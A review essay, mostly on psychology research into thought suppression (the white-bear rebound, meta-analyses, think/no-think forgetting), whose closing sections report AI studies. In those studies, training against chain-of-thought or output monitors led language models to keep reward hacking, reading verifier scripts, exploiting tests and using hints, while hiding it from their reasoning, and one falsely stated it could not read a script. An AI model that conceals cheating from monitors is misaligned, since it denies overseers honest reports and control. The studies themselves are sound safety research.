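Mamat and colleagues offer no new data for their objection, and they partly agree with Wegner, who also thought that load interrupts an effortful process. Their objection doesn't easily explain some of the existing results. In the word-association experiment, hurried and unhurried participants did the same sequence of tasks, so the number of switches can't explain why the hurried ones did worse. In the colour-naming experiment, people had a number to remember before every word in both load conditions, and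 only the longer number had the effect. Mamat and colleagues could reply that five digits need more rehearsal than two, and so more switching within each trial. The mood result is harder for them to explain. If the number brought the recalled event back to mind, it should have pushed people's moods towards that event whatever mood they were aiming for, but the reported change depended on their aim.

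Mamat and colleagues suggest that a load without task switching might not make a suppressed thought return. Wegner used a load close to this in a later experiment, described in his 2009 review. People who were trying to fall asleep as quickly as possible had particular trouble doing so while Sousa marches played. Listening to a march requires no response, so they had no second task. But trying to sleep is different from keeping a thought out of mind. A version that asked people not to think of a white bear would need background noise distracting enough to act as a load, and a group that heard the same noise with no instruction to suppress.

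## How well does the rebound replicate?

To measure the rebound more precisely, psychologists have averaged the results of many experiments in meta-analyses, which put the results on a common scale and usually give more weight to the more precise ones. Three teams have done this, and all three found a rebound. In the latest analysis, the rebound is small, and it disappears after a correction for the bias that arises when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

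### The three meta-analyses

The first meta-analysis was Abramowitz, Tolin and Street's *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression: a meta-analysis of controlled studies* (2001). According to *Emotion Regulation*, a textbook chapter, it covered 28 studies and found that people thought about the target less while suppressing it and more afterward. It found a small to moderate rebound, depending on the thought and how experimenters measured it.

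They also checked whether patients rebound more than other people. This might be expected because some theories of emotional disorders hold that people keep their unwanted thoughts going by suppressing them, and the prediction gave the rebound much of its importance. Patients didn't rebound more, although only eight of the studies included them.

Magee, Harden and Teachman (2012), in *Psychopathology and thought suppression*, expected that people with a diagnosed psychological disorder or similar symptoms would have more recurrences of a thought while suppressing it. They found no overall difference, and people with symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder had somewhat fewer recurrences than people without a disorder. These results weaken the case for treating the white bear as a model of clinical obsessions, but they don't bear on whether the rebound exists.

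Wang and colleagues pooled 31 studies from 1987 to 2015. They suspected that the earlier meta-analyses had missed the ironic effect during suppression because they hadn't separated experiments with a cognitive load from those without one. They report effect sizes (d), where a positive d means that people who suppressed a thought had it more often, or had it more readily in mind, than people who concentrated on it.

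| | Samples | d | 95% confidence interval | Chance that a random suppressor scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no load | 35 | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 | 16% |
| During suppression, with load | 7 | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 | 59% |
| Afterwards, all samples | 41 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 | 55% |
| Afterwards, load during suppression | 3 | 0.08 | −0.75 to 0.90 | 52% |

The last column turns d into a probability. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the chance that a randomly chosen suppressor scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group is

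Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the rebound this is Φ(0.134), or about 0.55, and with no effect it would be 0.50. Someone who kept betting that the suppressor would have more bear thoughts afterwards would win about 55 bets in 100.

The rebound also varies widely between samples. Wang and colleagues estimate that 72% of this variation is beyond what chance would produce, and that the underlying effects have a standard deviation of about 0.4. With an average of 0.19, the true rebound would be zero or negative in roughly a third of experimental set-ups.

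### Are the disappointing studies missing?

Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, counted how often suppressors had fewer target thoughts afterwards than the comparison group, the opposite of a rebound. This happened in 18% of cases in the 2001 meta-analysis and 46% in the latest one. Niczyporuk suggests that the rebound may be an artefact of publication bias.

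Some reversals would occur by chance even if the effect is real. A typical sample in the latest analysis had about 30 people. If the true d were 0.19 in every study, two groups of 15 would show a reversed rebound about 30% of the time. If there were no effect, they would show a reversal 50% of the time. The observed rate was 46%, which is closer to the rate expected with no effect.

Wang and colleagues tested for publication bias more formally. A small study needs a large effect to reach significance, so publication bias should leave the smaller published studies with larger effects. They fitted a line relating each study's effect to its imprecision, then used it to estimate the effect a perfectly precise study would find. The estimate for the rebound was −0.07, which doesn't differ significantly from zero. Wang and colleagues warn that the method is unreliable when studies vary as much as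 these do, and that it can't confirm that anyone held results back.

There is another reason for caution about that correction, which comes from the individual results in their appendix. In the four largest samples that measured the rebound, of 87 to 144 people, it was slightly reversed every time. That looks damning. But three of the four come from the same group of researchers, who had no separate comparison group and instead compared each person's final period with that person's own baseline. By then, people had already spent two periods on the same thought, and boredom could have hidden a rebound. The results differ by design:

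| Comparison | Samples | Reversed | Average rebound (d, unweighted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, with a final expression period for both | 25 | 11 | 0.19 |
| Two groups doing the two tasks in opposite orders, as in 1987 | 11 | 4 | 0.32 |
| One group, compared with its own baseline | 5 | 4 | −0.10 |

Without the five samples in the last row, the relation between sample size and effect reverses. Of the remaining 36 samples, the nine with at least 40 people have an average rebound of 0.53, and the 27 smaller ones average 0.13. Publication bias should produce the opposite pattern. These are simple averages and the cutoff of 40 is arbitrary, so they aren't reliable estimates, but they suggest that the correction partly reflects a difference between designs.

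The appendix also contains more direct evidence of publication bias. Eight of the 41 samples come from unpublished dissertations and theses, and their average rebound is −0.09, compared with 0.25 for the 33 published samples. Four of the unpublished samples consisted of people with clinical symptoms, but the other four also average about zero.

Wang and colleagues left out eight more eligible studies because they couldn't obtain the figures they needed. One is a 1998 dissertation by P. Gildston called *Nonreplicating white bears and other irrepressible cautions*, whose title suggests that it found no rebound. Another is the work in which Förster and Liberman found one, so the omissions may have removed evidence both for and against the rebound.

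### Compared with whom?

The choice of comparison group affects all of these numbers. Wang and colleagues included only studies that compared suppressors with people told to concentrate on the thought, and left out studies whose only comparison group could think about anything. They based this choice on Wegner's theory. Concentration, like suppression, takes effort and has a goal, so it can produce the opposite of what the person intends. Thinking freely can't fail in this way because it has no goal.

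That is a sensible way to test the theory, but most people with an unwanted thought would want to know whether leaving it alone is better than trying to avoid it. Outside certain kinds of therapy, few are choosing between avoiding the thought and concentrating on it for five minutes.

The d of −1.38 means that people told not to think of something thought of it much less than people told to think of it, which is unsurprising. It doesn't show that suppression brought the thought below its natural level. The comparison under load raises the same doubt as the word-association experiment, because load disrupts concentration as well as suppression. Wang and colleagues attribute the ironic effect to suppressors having the thought more and concentrators having it less, so the d of 0.34 doesn't show that suppressors under load had the thought more often than people who weren't trying to control it.

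The comparison group also matters after suppression. People who have been concentrating on the bear may be tired of it, as in the experiment with music, or they may have found more to say about it, which would hide a real rebound.

Purdon and Clark (2001), in *Suppression of obsession-like thoughts in nonclinical individuals*, avoided this problem. They randomly assigned 219 people to suppress or not suppress a neutral, positive or obsessional thought, then told everyone not to suppress it. Suppression didn't make any of the three kinds of thought more frequent. This study is not among the 31 in the latest meta-analysis. With about 110 people in each group, it would have missed a rebound of 0.19 roughly 70% of the time, so it is poor evidence against a small effect, but much better evidence against one as large as the 0.57 that Wang and colleagues give for the first white bear experiment.

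Purdon and Clark found that people felt more discomfort and were in a worse mood after suppressing obsessional thoughts than after suppressing other kinds of thoughts. Suppression may have caused this, or obsessional thoughts may just be more unpleasant.

Researchers don't always agree on which comparison is standard. Niczyporuk describes a typical white bear experiment as one in which the control group thinks freely throughout, but the most recent pooled estimate in the same review comes entirely from studies in which the comparison group concentrated.

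### What load changes

Defenders of Wegner's theory reply that many of the failed experiments lacked the conditions the theory requires. Wang and colleagues argue that an experiment without load does not validly test immediate enhancement, and that earlier meta-analyses were misleading because they ignored this. Their results fit the argument, since the effect during suppression is strongly negative without load and positive with it.

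Load may well explain the difference between samples with and without it, but so may the type of measure, which also differed between the two groups. Of the seven samples with load, the five that showed immediate enhancement all used measures other than self-report, such as colour naming. The two that used self-report showed the reverse. Of the 35 samples without load, 34 used self-report, and the one exception had a large positive effect (0.99). Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that the measure explains the difference, and they acknowledge that they compared separate sets of experiments rather than people with and without load in the same experiment.

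One study in their appendix fits neither pattern. Trinder and Salkovskis had people suppress their own intrusive thoughts for four days outside the laboratory. Even with no added load, those who suppressed reported many more of the thoughts (d = 1.67). The study had only 32 participants, but the fixed-length laboratory tasks lasted ten minutes or less and may not predict well what happens when someone keeps suppressing for days.

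Load is linked to thoughts during suppression, but nobody has shown that it affects the later rebound. The pooled estimate for rebound after suppression under load comes from three samples totaling 81 people, with results of 0.80, −0.27 and −0.47. In the study with the positive result, the load was a painful task and the pain was also what people were trying to suppress, which is quite unlike holding a number in memory while trying not to think of a bear. The evidence doesn't rule out an effect on the rebound either, since the confidence interval for the difference that load makes runs from −0.95 to 0.72. In all three samples the load ended when suppression did, so they can't show what a distraction afterwards would do.

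The defenders' reply might hold for immediate enhancement, but Wang and colleagues expect the rebound to appear with or without load. The absence of load therefore can't explain the weak results in the other 38 samples.

### What are people counting?

Purdon (2020), in the encyclopedia article *Thought Suppression*, objects that psychologists have accepted the ironic increase as fact even though the results are highly inconsistent and depend heavily on artefacts of the experiments. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a thought. Niczyporuk gives the example of someone who pictures the bear's teeth, or briefly remembers the instruction that mentioned the bear. It is unclear whether that person should ring the bell. If people who have been suppressing decide this differently from people who have been concentrating, the two groups will report different numbers even if they had the same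 thoughts.

People told to avoid the bear may also leave out fleeting thoughts of it to look cooperative. This would make suppression seem more successful than it was and could hide immediate enhancement. They no longer have that reason to leave thoughts out once the instruction ends. Purdon adds that experiments need to consider people's history with a thought and how much they want to be rid of it. People have little history with thoughts of a white bear and little desire to be rid of them.

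Indirect measures avoid some of these problems, but it isn't clear that they measure the same thing, since a word can be easy to bring to mind without occurring to someone. Niczyporuk points out that many studies never check whether these measures correlate with the number of thoughts people report, and that those that do check don't consistently find a correlation.

### New attempts at replication

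Wang and colleagues call for large preregistered replications, in several laboratories where possible. In a preregistered study, researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to hide a null result or search for a favourable one. A replication would need about 435 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.19. In the latest meta-analysis, the largest sample used to measure the rebound against a separate comparison group had 87 people in total.

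*The relationship between reported individual differences in thought suppression and rebound effect* (Scheibner, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, describes an attempt at the University of Groningen to replicate the experiment by Wenzlaff and colleagues on mood and suppression. The target thought was a white whale, in case the students recognised the bear. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 119 participants but tested 61, with as few as nine in one of the four conditions. They found no rebound. However, students told to suppress thoughts of the whale hadn't initially reported significantly fewer of them than students told to express them, so there may have been little suppression to rebound from.

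In a December 2025 review, Niczyporuk still judged that the rebound had not been replicated enough. Niczyporuk mentions an ongoing registered replication at several sites for the think/no-think procedure, in which people block a memory when they see a reminder of it, but none for the white bear procedure.

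## Can people practise suppressing a thought without a rebound?

A white bear experiment usually gives people one instruction and a few minutes to follow it. Someone with a real unwanted memory has to deal with it for much longer, and reminders often bring it back. The think/no-think procedure imitates that situation by having people block the same memory many times, each time after a reminder. On a later memory test, they recall the blocked memories slightly less well on average than memories they left alone, which is the opposite of a rebound.

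### One word pair from start to finish

Anderson and Green (2001), in *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control*, had students learn 40 pairs of unrelated words, such as "ordeal" and "roach". The students saw each pair for five seconds, then practised saying the second word when shown the first, until they could recall at least half of the pairs.

The experimenters then showed the student which cue words to leave unanswered, including "ordeal". Whenever "ordeal" appeared, the student had to look at it for four seconds without letting "roach" come to mind, and heard a beep if they said "roach". Two-thirds of the trials called for an answer, which kept up the habit of responding. The student blocked some words once, some 8 times and some 16 times. Sixteen blocks add up to only about a minute. A few pairs didn't appear in this phase and served as the baseline.

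Finally, the experimenters told the students that the earlier rule no longer applied and asked for the response to every cue. Students recalled fewer of the words they had blocked 16 times than of the baseline words, and the more often they had blocked a word, the less likely they were to recall it. Psychologists call this suppression-induced forgetting.

That result could arise even if the memory of "roach" were intact. A student who stares at "ordeal" and thinks about an exam instead may later find the exam getting in the way of "roach". (In negative cueing, the white bear student's substitute thoughts were supposed to do the opposite and lead back to the bear.) Or the link between the two words may have weakened. In either case, a new cue should bring "roach" back. Anderson and Green therefore also tested students with new cues such as "insect r__", and recall of the blocked words was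 still below baseline. They concluded that the memory itself had become harder to reach.

Two more experiments tested whether students remembered the words but held them back. Paying students for correct answers made little difference. Telling them that suppressed words should come back more easily also made little difference, although most of them believed it.

### What the memory test can and can't detect

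Students in a white bear experiment have to keep in mind the thought they are meant to avoid. Mamat and Anderson (2023) argue in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* that this is why the white bear procedure may carry a risk of rebound that think/no-think doesn't. In think/no-think, the reminder is on the screen and students only have to stop one response to it.

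The scoring is also less ambiguous, since a word is either right or wrong. Researchers can also compare the results with baseline words, which people neither suppressed nor concentrated on.

But like the 1987 expression period, the test measures recall on request, not how often a thought comes to mind unprompted. A memory might still intrude even if it is hard to retrieve on request, or never intrude even if it is easy to retrieve.

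### Does the forgetting replicate?

Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect early on. In 2006, Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues reported three failed attempts in *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*.

The largest summary so far is more favourable. In *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression*, Clark, Todorovic and colleagues (2025) pooled 500 effects from 120 studies and found an effect size (d) of roughly 0.20 to 0.40. People forgot about 6% more of the blocked items when tested with the original cue, and 5 to 6% more with a new one. In an experiment with 12 blocked words, that is less than one word per person. With the original cue, the effect was larger when people had more practice, and larger for personal memories and worries about the future than for words or pictures. Results varied a good deal between studies.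 Anderson is a co-author of the paper.

*Suppression-induced forgetting* (Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues, 2023) is the most serious opposing evidence. The researchers preregistered their method and tested 150 people by video call while an experimenter watched. Each person blocked 12 words, 12 times each.

| Words recalled | Blocked | Baseline | d (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the original cue | 78.6% | 79.1% | 0.03 (−0.13 to 0.20) |
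| With a new cue | 72.8% | 73.9% | 0.06 (−0.12 to 0.24) |

The intervals only just reach the bottom of the range that Clark and colleagues give. Poor compliance doesn't seem to be the reason. Wiechert and colleagues asked people whether they had failed to follow the instructions, for instance by waiting for a trial to end and then checking that they still remembered the word. They excluded 15 people whose answers suggested too much noncompliance, and the 63 who reported none showed no reliable forgetting either.

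The replication team couldn't rule out the online setting as the reason they didn't find significant forgetting. Herholz, in a master's thesis comparing online and in-person testing, mentions that a laboratory version of the same replication did find it. This suggests the setting mattered, but Mamat and Anderson also worked by video call and found the effect, using three times as many repetitions and people's own worries instead of word pairs.

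The pooled figure may also be too high. According to Wiechert and colleagues, a 2021 meta-analysis by Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues found signs that some null results from healthy people were missing from the literature. They add that pooled estimates tend to be about three times as large as those from replication projects. Dividing a d of 0.30 by three gives 0.10, which would be compatible with their own null result.

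A more recent laboratory experiment was also inconclusive. Wolsink, Jacob and Merz (2026), in *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up Later*, tested 80 people, who recalled about 87% of blocked words and 89% of baseline words. The difference was significant (p = 0.040), but a Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for an effect against the evidence for none, found about equal evidence for each. Wolsink and colleagues suggest that the conditions could have been better, for example with more breaks and a check that people had slept enough. They may be right, but if the forgetting depends on people being rested and closely supervised, it is less likely to help anyone at home.

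The multisite registered replication that was still under way at the time of Niczyporuk's review tests two common instructions, one to think of something else and one to keep the mind blank, according to its project page, *Controlling unwanted memories* (2021). Kevin van Schie was due to present the project at the Association for Psychological Science (APS) convention in Barcelona on 29 May 2026. The session summary, APS's *Forgetting By Design* (2026), describes memory suppression as observable but sensitive to context, though it covers several projects and gives no figures. The team doesn't appear to have published its results yet.

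The two sides of this dispute disagree about whether practice makes people forget a little or has no effect, and neither would be a rebound. If blocking a word made it easier to recall later, people should have remembered the blocked words better than the baseline words. On average they didn't, even in the failed replication.

### Three days of blocking fears

Mamat and Anderson wanted to know whether the same would hold for upsetting thoughts, which many therapies discourage patients from suppressing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they recruited 120 adults from 16 countries. Each participant listed 20 fears, 20 hopes and 36 neutral events that could happen to them within two years. They had to have thought about each fear at least three times in the past six months. For every event, participants chose a cue word and a one-word detail. To give an invented example, someone afraid of failing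 a driving test might have picked "licence" and "roundabout".

The researchers randomly assigned 61 people to suppress fears and 59 to suppress neutral events. Each person suppressed eight events, which an algorithm matched with eight similar ones that the person did not suppress. When a cue appeared in red, the person had four seconds to recognise the event and then block any further thought or image of it, without replacing it with another thought. They did this 12 times a day for each event over three days, for a total of 36 times and nearly two and a half minutes per event. In between, they practised imagining hopes or other neutral events.

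Immediately after training, people recalled fewer details of the suppressed events than of the matched ones, and the suppressed events had lost more of their vividness. This was true of both fears and neutral events. People's emotional reactions to the suppressed events had also weakened slightly more (p = 0.044).

Only one person in 120 recalled more details of the suppressed events after training than before. This is limited evidence against a rebound, because everyone had to reach more than 90% accuracy before training began, which left most people little room to improve. The ratings of vividness and anxiety are more informative, especially when compared with the same ratings for events that people left alone.

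| People showing an increase since before training | Suppressed events | Matched events left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Details recalled (120 people) | 1 | 5 |
| Vividness of fears (61) | 6 | 5 |
| Vividness of neutral events (59) | 15 | 14 |
| Anxiety about fears (61) | 15 | 15 |
| Vividness of fears, three months later (61) | 14 | 21 |
| Vividness of neutral events, three months later (59) | 15 | 13 |

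Some people found their suppressed fears more vivid or more worrying afterwards. About as many said the same of fears they hadn't suppressed, so suppression is probably not the cause. People with stronger fears, or more anxiety or depression, didn't do worse, and their suppressed fears lost more vividness than other people's.

Three months later, the extra forgetting had gone, and people recalled suppressed and matched events about equally well. Recall of the suppressed events was still far below its level before training. This wasn't a rebound, because people didn't recall the suppressed events better than the matched ones.

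### Did it improve their mental health?

Mamat and Anderson measured depression, anxiety, worry, well-being, and positive and negative mood. On an index combining all six, people who had suppressed fears improved more than those who had suppressed neutral events, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Worry and negative mood fell by similar amounts in both groups.

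After three months, the groups no longer differed on the combined index. People who had suppressed fears were still less depressed than before training, and a model of change over time suggested that their depression had fallen faster than the other group's. This was the only such model the researchers could fit, so it deserves less weight than the index.

A more durable result was that, in the group that suppressed fears, people with the highest trait anxiety (a general tendency to be anxious) improved most. The correlation was about 0.5 both immediately and three months later. This probably wasn't just extreme scores drifting back towards the average, because that should have happened in the neutral group too, where the correlation was weak at first and close to zero after three months. The eleven people in the fears group with probable post-traumatic stress disorder also improved on several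 measures, but that is a very small number on which to base advice to patients.

The sample as a whole was also narrow. Ninety-three of the 120 participants were women, the average age was 27, and most came from a Cambridge research unit's volunteer panels. They rated their own moods and knew what they had been practising. By the follow-up, 82% said they had gone on suppressing the trained fears, and those who used suppression more had improved more. Suppression may have helped them, or people who felt better may have found it easier to keep up.

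The comparison group is a bigger problem. It also practised suppression, for just as long and with the same contact with an experimenter, so it is a good control for expectations and attention. But this means the experiment compared suppressing one thing with suppressing another. No group went without training, so we can't tell how much either group would have improved anyway.

The two groups also differed in their exposure to reminders of their fears. The fears group saw these reminders hundreds of times and nothing bad happened, which resembles exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear until it frightens them less. Mamat and Anderson think their method partly works this way. A group that saw the same reminders without blocking any thoughts would help separate the effects of exposure and suppression. Exposure is less likely to explain the forgetting, since repeated reminders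 would normally strengthen a memory.

These gaps don't much weaken the finding that there was no rebound, because it comes from comparing each person's suppressed events with their own matched events. Testing the claim that suppression training is good for people requires another experiment.

### How close is this to training a model?

Training a language model is more like practised suppression than like five minutes of trying not to think of a white bear, because it also takes many attempts and its effects outlast the penalty. In a think/no-think experiment, people see the same cue repeatedly, hear a beep when they fail to suppress the thought, and then bring whatever they have learned to a test where the suppression rule no longer applies.

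The experiment resembles penalising a model's written reasoning only in its use of the beep, which sounded only when a student said the word aloud. In a fourth experiment, Anderson and Green asked 16 students to recall "roach" silently but not say it. They outwardly behaved like the students who had blocked the thought, but they showed no forgetting. The forgetting therefore depended on the instruction to block the thought, which the experimenters had to trust students to follow. A penalty on a model's written reasoning acts only on what the model writes. The students also had nothing to gain by thinking of "roach" during the blocking trials, whereas a model can still benefit from cheating if it doesn't write about it.

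## What happens to a model's visible reasoning when training penalises bad behaviour?

The simplest way to penalise a model for misbehaving is to subtract a monitor's score from the reward for the task:

R = T − λM.

Here T is the task reward, M is the monitor's score for the attempt, and the weight λ sets how much a bad score reduces the total reward. In the earlier example, where each flag subtracted one point, λ was 1.

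The formula has no term for cheating, so a cheat lowers the reward only if the monitor flags it. Raising λ to 10 doesn't change that, because λ multiplies the monitor's score, which is zero for a missed cheat. If a pass earns 1 and the model can solve a hard problem honestly 30% of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average and a missed cheat earns 1, whatever the value of λ. The penalty may still produce honesty, for instance if the model never tries cheating without writing about it, because training can only reinforce what the model tries.

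### Penalising the reasoning

OpenAI showed in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its chain of thought can cause obfuscation, where the model still behaves badly but the monitor can't detect it (reported in Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*).

Other researchers have since found the same thing in small models. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model on hard mathematics problems using a flawed scorer that accepted any negative number as correct. A monitor checked the model's reasoning for signs of exploiting this flaw, and the model earned reward both for its answer and for satisfying the monitor. It learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the flaw.

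*Monitorability Is Trainable*, which shares several authors with that paper, gives figures for a programming version. The model had to write code that passed some visible tests, and the researchers used hidden tests to catch hacks, meaning code that worked only for the visible ones. After training against the monitor, the model hacked the tests in 86.3% of its attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those hacks. It flagged 2.9% of the attempts that weren't hacks, about twice the rate for hacks. The researchers chose this version of the model because it concealed its failures so well, so the figures show how far obfuscation can go but not how often a penalty leads to it.

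A better monitor can help only if the reasoning still contains something to find. Anwar and colleagues put a limit on this. Let I be the mutual information between the reasoning and the cheating, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about whether the model cheated, beyond what the prompt already reveals. Compared with reading the prompt alone, reading the reasoning can raise the accuracy of even a perfect monitor by at most

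√(2I).

If I is 0.005, the gain is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points. If training has reduced I to zero, the reasoning contains no information about the cheating that any monitor could use.

The damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* trained the obfuscating model further, this time rewarding it for reasoning that made its own output easier to predict. It also limited how much the output following any given reasoning could change, which discouraged the model from giving old words new meanings. This training didn't use a monitor. Hacking fell to 26.6%, correct solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining hacks. The improvement came mainly from the model writing different reasoning, which would have led it to correct code even before the extra training.

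Including false alarms, the monitor now flagged about 13% of all attempts. A developer who watched only the flags would have seen apparent cheating rise eightfold, even though real cheating had fallen by more than two-thirds. Without the limit on the output, hacking fell further, to 10.7%. This was a less useful way to stop cheating, because only 20.7% of solutions were correct and most attempts neither hacked nor solved the task.

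### Penalising only the output

As a precaution, OpenAI proposed training only against monitors that can't see the chain of thought, so that nothing the model writes in its reasoning can directly affect the monitor's score. But Korbak and colleagues had noticed that training a model to make its outputs look good might change its reasoning too, because the same weights usually help produce both.

Drori and colleagues tested this and found that it does. They call the effect feedback spillover and describe two ways it can happen.

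A model that learns to leave something out of its answers may become less likely to write it anywhere, including in its visible reasoning. One reason is that the same weights produce both. When training adjusts those weights to make a word rarer in the answers, it can also change how likely the word is in the reasoning.

The other way is through the order in which the model writes. Each word depends on the words before it, so reasoning that doesn't mention a cheat tends to lead to an output that doesn't mention it either. When that output earns a high reward, training reinforces the reasoning too.

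The mathematics of training makes this easier to see. Write x for the prompt, z for the reasoning and o for the output. The probability of a whole attempt is p(z|x), the probability of the reasoning, times p(o|x,z), the probability of the output given that reasoning. To raise the average reward, training moves the weights in a direction called the policy gradient, which is the average over attempts of

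R × [∇log p(z|x) + ∇log p(o|x,z)].

The first term in the brackets is the change to the weights that makes this reasoning more probable, and the other does the same for the output. The reward multiplies both. If the monitor sees only the output, then R = T − λM(o), and multiplying out gives

T∇log p(z|x) − λM(o)∇log p(z|x) + [T − λM(o)]∇log p(o|x,z).

In the middle term, the penalty on the output changes the probability of the reasoning. The monitor calculates M(o) without reading z, but over many attempts, training makes reasoning that usually leads to penalised outputs less probable.

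A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model solves every problem by reading a file of answers, and mentions the file in its reasoning in half of its attempts. It also mentions the file in its output in 80% of those attempts, and in 20% of the others. Each solution earns one point, and mentioning the file in the output loses one point. Attempts that mention the file in the reasoning therefore average 0.2 points, and the others average 0.8. Because the overall average is 0.5, training makes the model less likely to mention the file in its reasoning, even though the reasoning isn't graded and the model reads the file in every attempt.

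If the reasoning did not affect what the output mentioned, both kinds of attempt would receive the same average reward, and the middle term would have no such effect. The shared weights could still cause spillover through the last term.

### Three experiments with an output penalty

Drori and colleagues looked for spillover in three settings. In each, they rewarded a small model for completing a task and penalised some feature of its output. They measured the same feature in the reasoning but did not penalise it there. They averaged results over ten training runs for each condition.

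In one setting, the model Qwen3-8B had a puzzle to solve and access to a computer terminal. It submitted its answer by running a checking script that the researchers called the "verifier". They had changed the correct answers at random, so the only reliable way to find one was to read it in the script. They penalised output that contained the word "verifier". The trained model nearly always submitted the right answer, so it must still have been reading the script, but the word almost completely disappeared from its reasoning.

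A missing word is weak evidence that a model is hiding something, because the model can avoid the word and still describe what it is doing. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth", and the model typically wrote "answer" instead. They therefore also used a language model as a judge to penalise any output that mentioned reading the script's code. The judge found such mentions in 17% of the chains of thought without a penalty and 6% with it.

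The earlier version, which used the smaller Qwen3-4B, also lets us roughly distinguish hiding cheating from stopping it. A model could pass only by reading the script or tampering with it, so the pass rate is a reasonable estimate of how often it cheated. Dividing the judge's detections by that estimate gives the share of cheats that the reasoning disclosed.

| Training | Attempts that passed | Cheating detected in the reasoning | Share of cheats disclosed |
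|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.8% | about 32% | about 34% |
| Judge's penalty, 10,000 attempts | 82.6% | about 13% | about 16% |
| Judge's penalty, 40,000 attempts | 87% | 5% | about 6% |

Under the penalty, cheating fell by about an eighth and disclosure by about half. In a longer training run, the model cheated slightly more than in the shorter ones and disclosed even less. There was only one run of that length, so the rise in cheating may be chance, but the penalty clearly changed the reasoning much more than the behaviour. In most attempts, the output also included a statement that the model couldn't read the script, in the same turn as the command that read it.

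Another setting used questions with randomised answers. Each question came with a hint that revealed the answer, such as a remark about what a professor had said. The judge penalised outputs that mentioned the hint. The model, again Qwen3-4B, kept using the hints to answer but mentioned them much less often in its reasoning. As in the terminal setting, the researchers knew what the model was doing because it couldn't otherwise have earned the task reward.

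In the remaining setting, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and the penalty applied if its output contained the fully expanded derivative. The prompt included examples of a method that didn't require the expansion, but the model didn't use this method before training. After training with the penalty, the expansion disappeared from both the reasoning and the output.

That is spillover but not obfuscation, because the penalised behaviour was writing the expansion and the model no longer writes it anywhere. The researchers accept this and treat the result as evidence that an output penalty can change the kind of reasoning a model does. The evidence for obfuscation therefore comes from the terminal and hints cases, where the behaviour continued but less of it appeared in the reasoning.

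### Separating the reasoning from the output

Drori and colleagues tried a remedy for each route. To address the shared weights, they used two models, a "Mind" that writes the reasoning and a "Face" that reads it and writes the output. Training the Face to avoid a word then doesn't change the weights that produce the reasoning. The name "Mind and Face" comes from a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

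It doesn't remove the middle term of the formula, however. If the Mind receives the full reward, training still favours reasoning that leads the Face to produce clean outputs. The other remedy, reward targeting, deletes that term and leaves

T∇log p(z|x) + [T − λM(o)]∇log p(o|x,z).

The reasoning now receives only the task reward, and the penalty applies only to the output. In the invented example, every attempt solved the problem, so open and silent reasoning would receive the same reward and training would favour neither. But if a single model writes both the reasoning and the output, the last term can still change the reasoning through the shared weights. With both remedies, the penalty does not directly train the Mind.

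| Setting | Detected in reasoning, penalty alone | Detected in reasoning, both remedies | Training reward, penalty alone | Training reward, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, banned word | about 0% | about 85% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Terminal, judge | 6% | 21% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Derivatives | near 0% | about 26% | high | about 1.0 |
| Hints | much less than with no penalty | about the same as with no penalty | high | close to 0 |

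In the terminal, the combination removed the spillover without reducing reward. For the derivatives, the remedies restored most of the missing expansions. With the judge, removing the spillover only returned the reasoning to its earlier level, at which it usually didn't disclose the cheat. The remedies can prevent a penalty from making the reasoning less informative, but they can't add information that the reasoning lacked without the penalty.

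The remedies failed with the hints. Together, they kept the reasoning open, but the training reward fell almost to zero. That reward combines the task and the penalty, so the model could have stopped finding the answers, or it could have found them and kept mentioning the hints in its output. Each remedy alone preserved more of the reward but did less to prevent spillover. This failure matters because a developer who has to choose between a model that performs well and one that reasons openly may not choose the open one.

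Running two models also uses more computing, which the researchers put at no more than twice that of an ordinary model. In their earlier terminal experiment, training took 30% longer with two models of the same size, before any attempt to make it more efficient. A smaller model might work as the Face, since turning finished reasoning into an answer is the easier job.

### Would a large model do the same?

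These were small models in purpose-built environments. Each model trained on a single task, and cheating took little or no reasoning. In the terminal task, honest work couldn't earn the reward, and the judge saw only the model's explanation of its commands, not the commands themselves, so the model could score well only by cheating and not mentioning it. Commercial training involves many tasks, most of which presumably have honest solutions, so a penalty there is more likely to make the model behave well.

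This is a good reason not to apply the percentages to commercial models, but a less convincing reason to dismiss spillover altogether. The first banned words the team tried produced it, and the judge's instructions needed only a few changes, so the team didn't have to search for environments where it would occur. The middle term of the formula is also present whenever a developer rewards a whole attempt for its output, whatever the model's size. Size is more likely to affect the shared-weights route, because a larger model may distinguish more sharply between reasoning and output.

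Some evidence from larger models comes from *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026). They trained three models, the largest with about 120 billion weights, using rewards that conflicted with the instructions. One reward favoured answers that broke a word limit, another favoured rating Gemini's answers above Claude's when people had rated them equally, and a third favoured code that passed only some of its tests. The models did what the reward favoured in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct rewards. A monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of those cases. On the word-limit task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, but the output could be three times too long.

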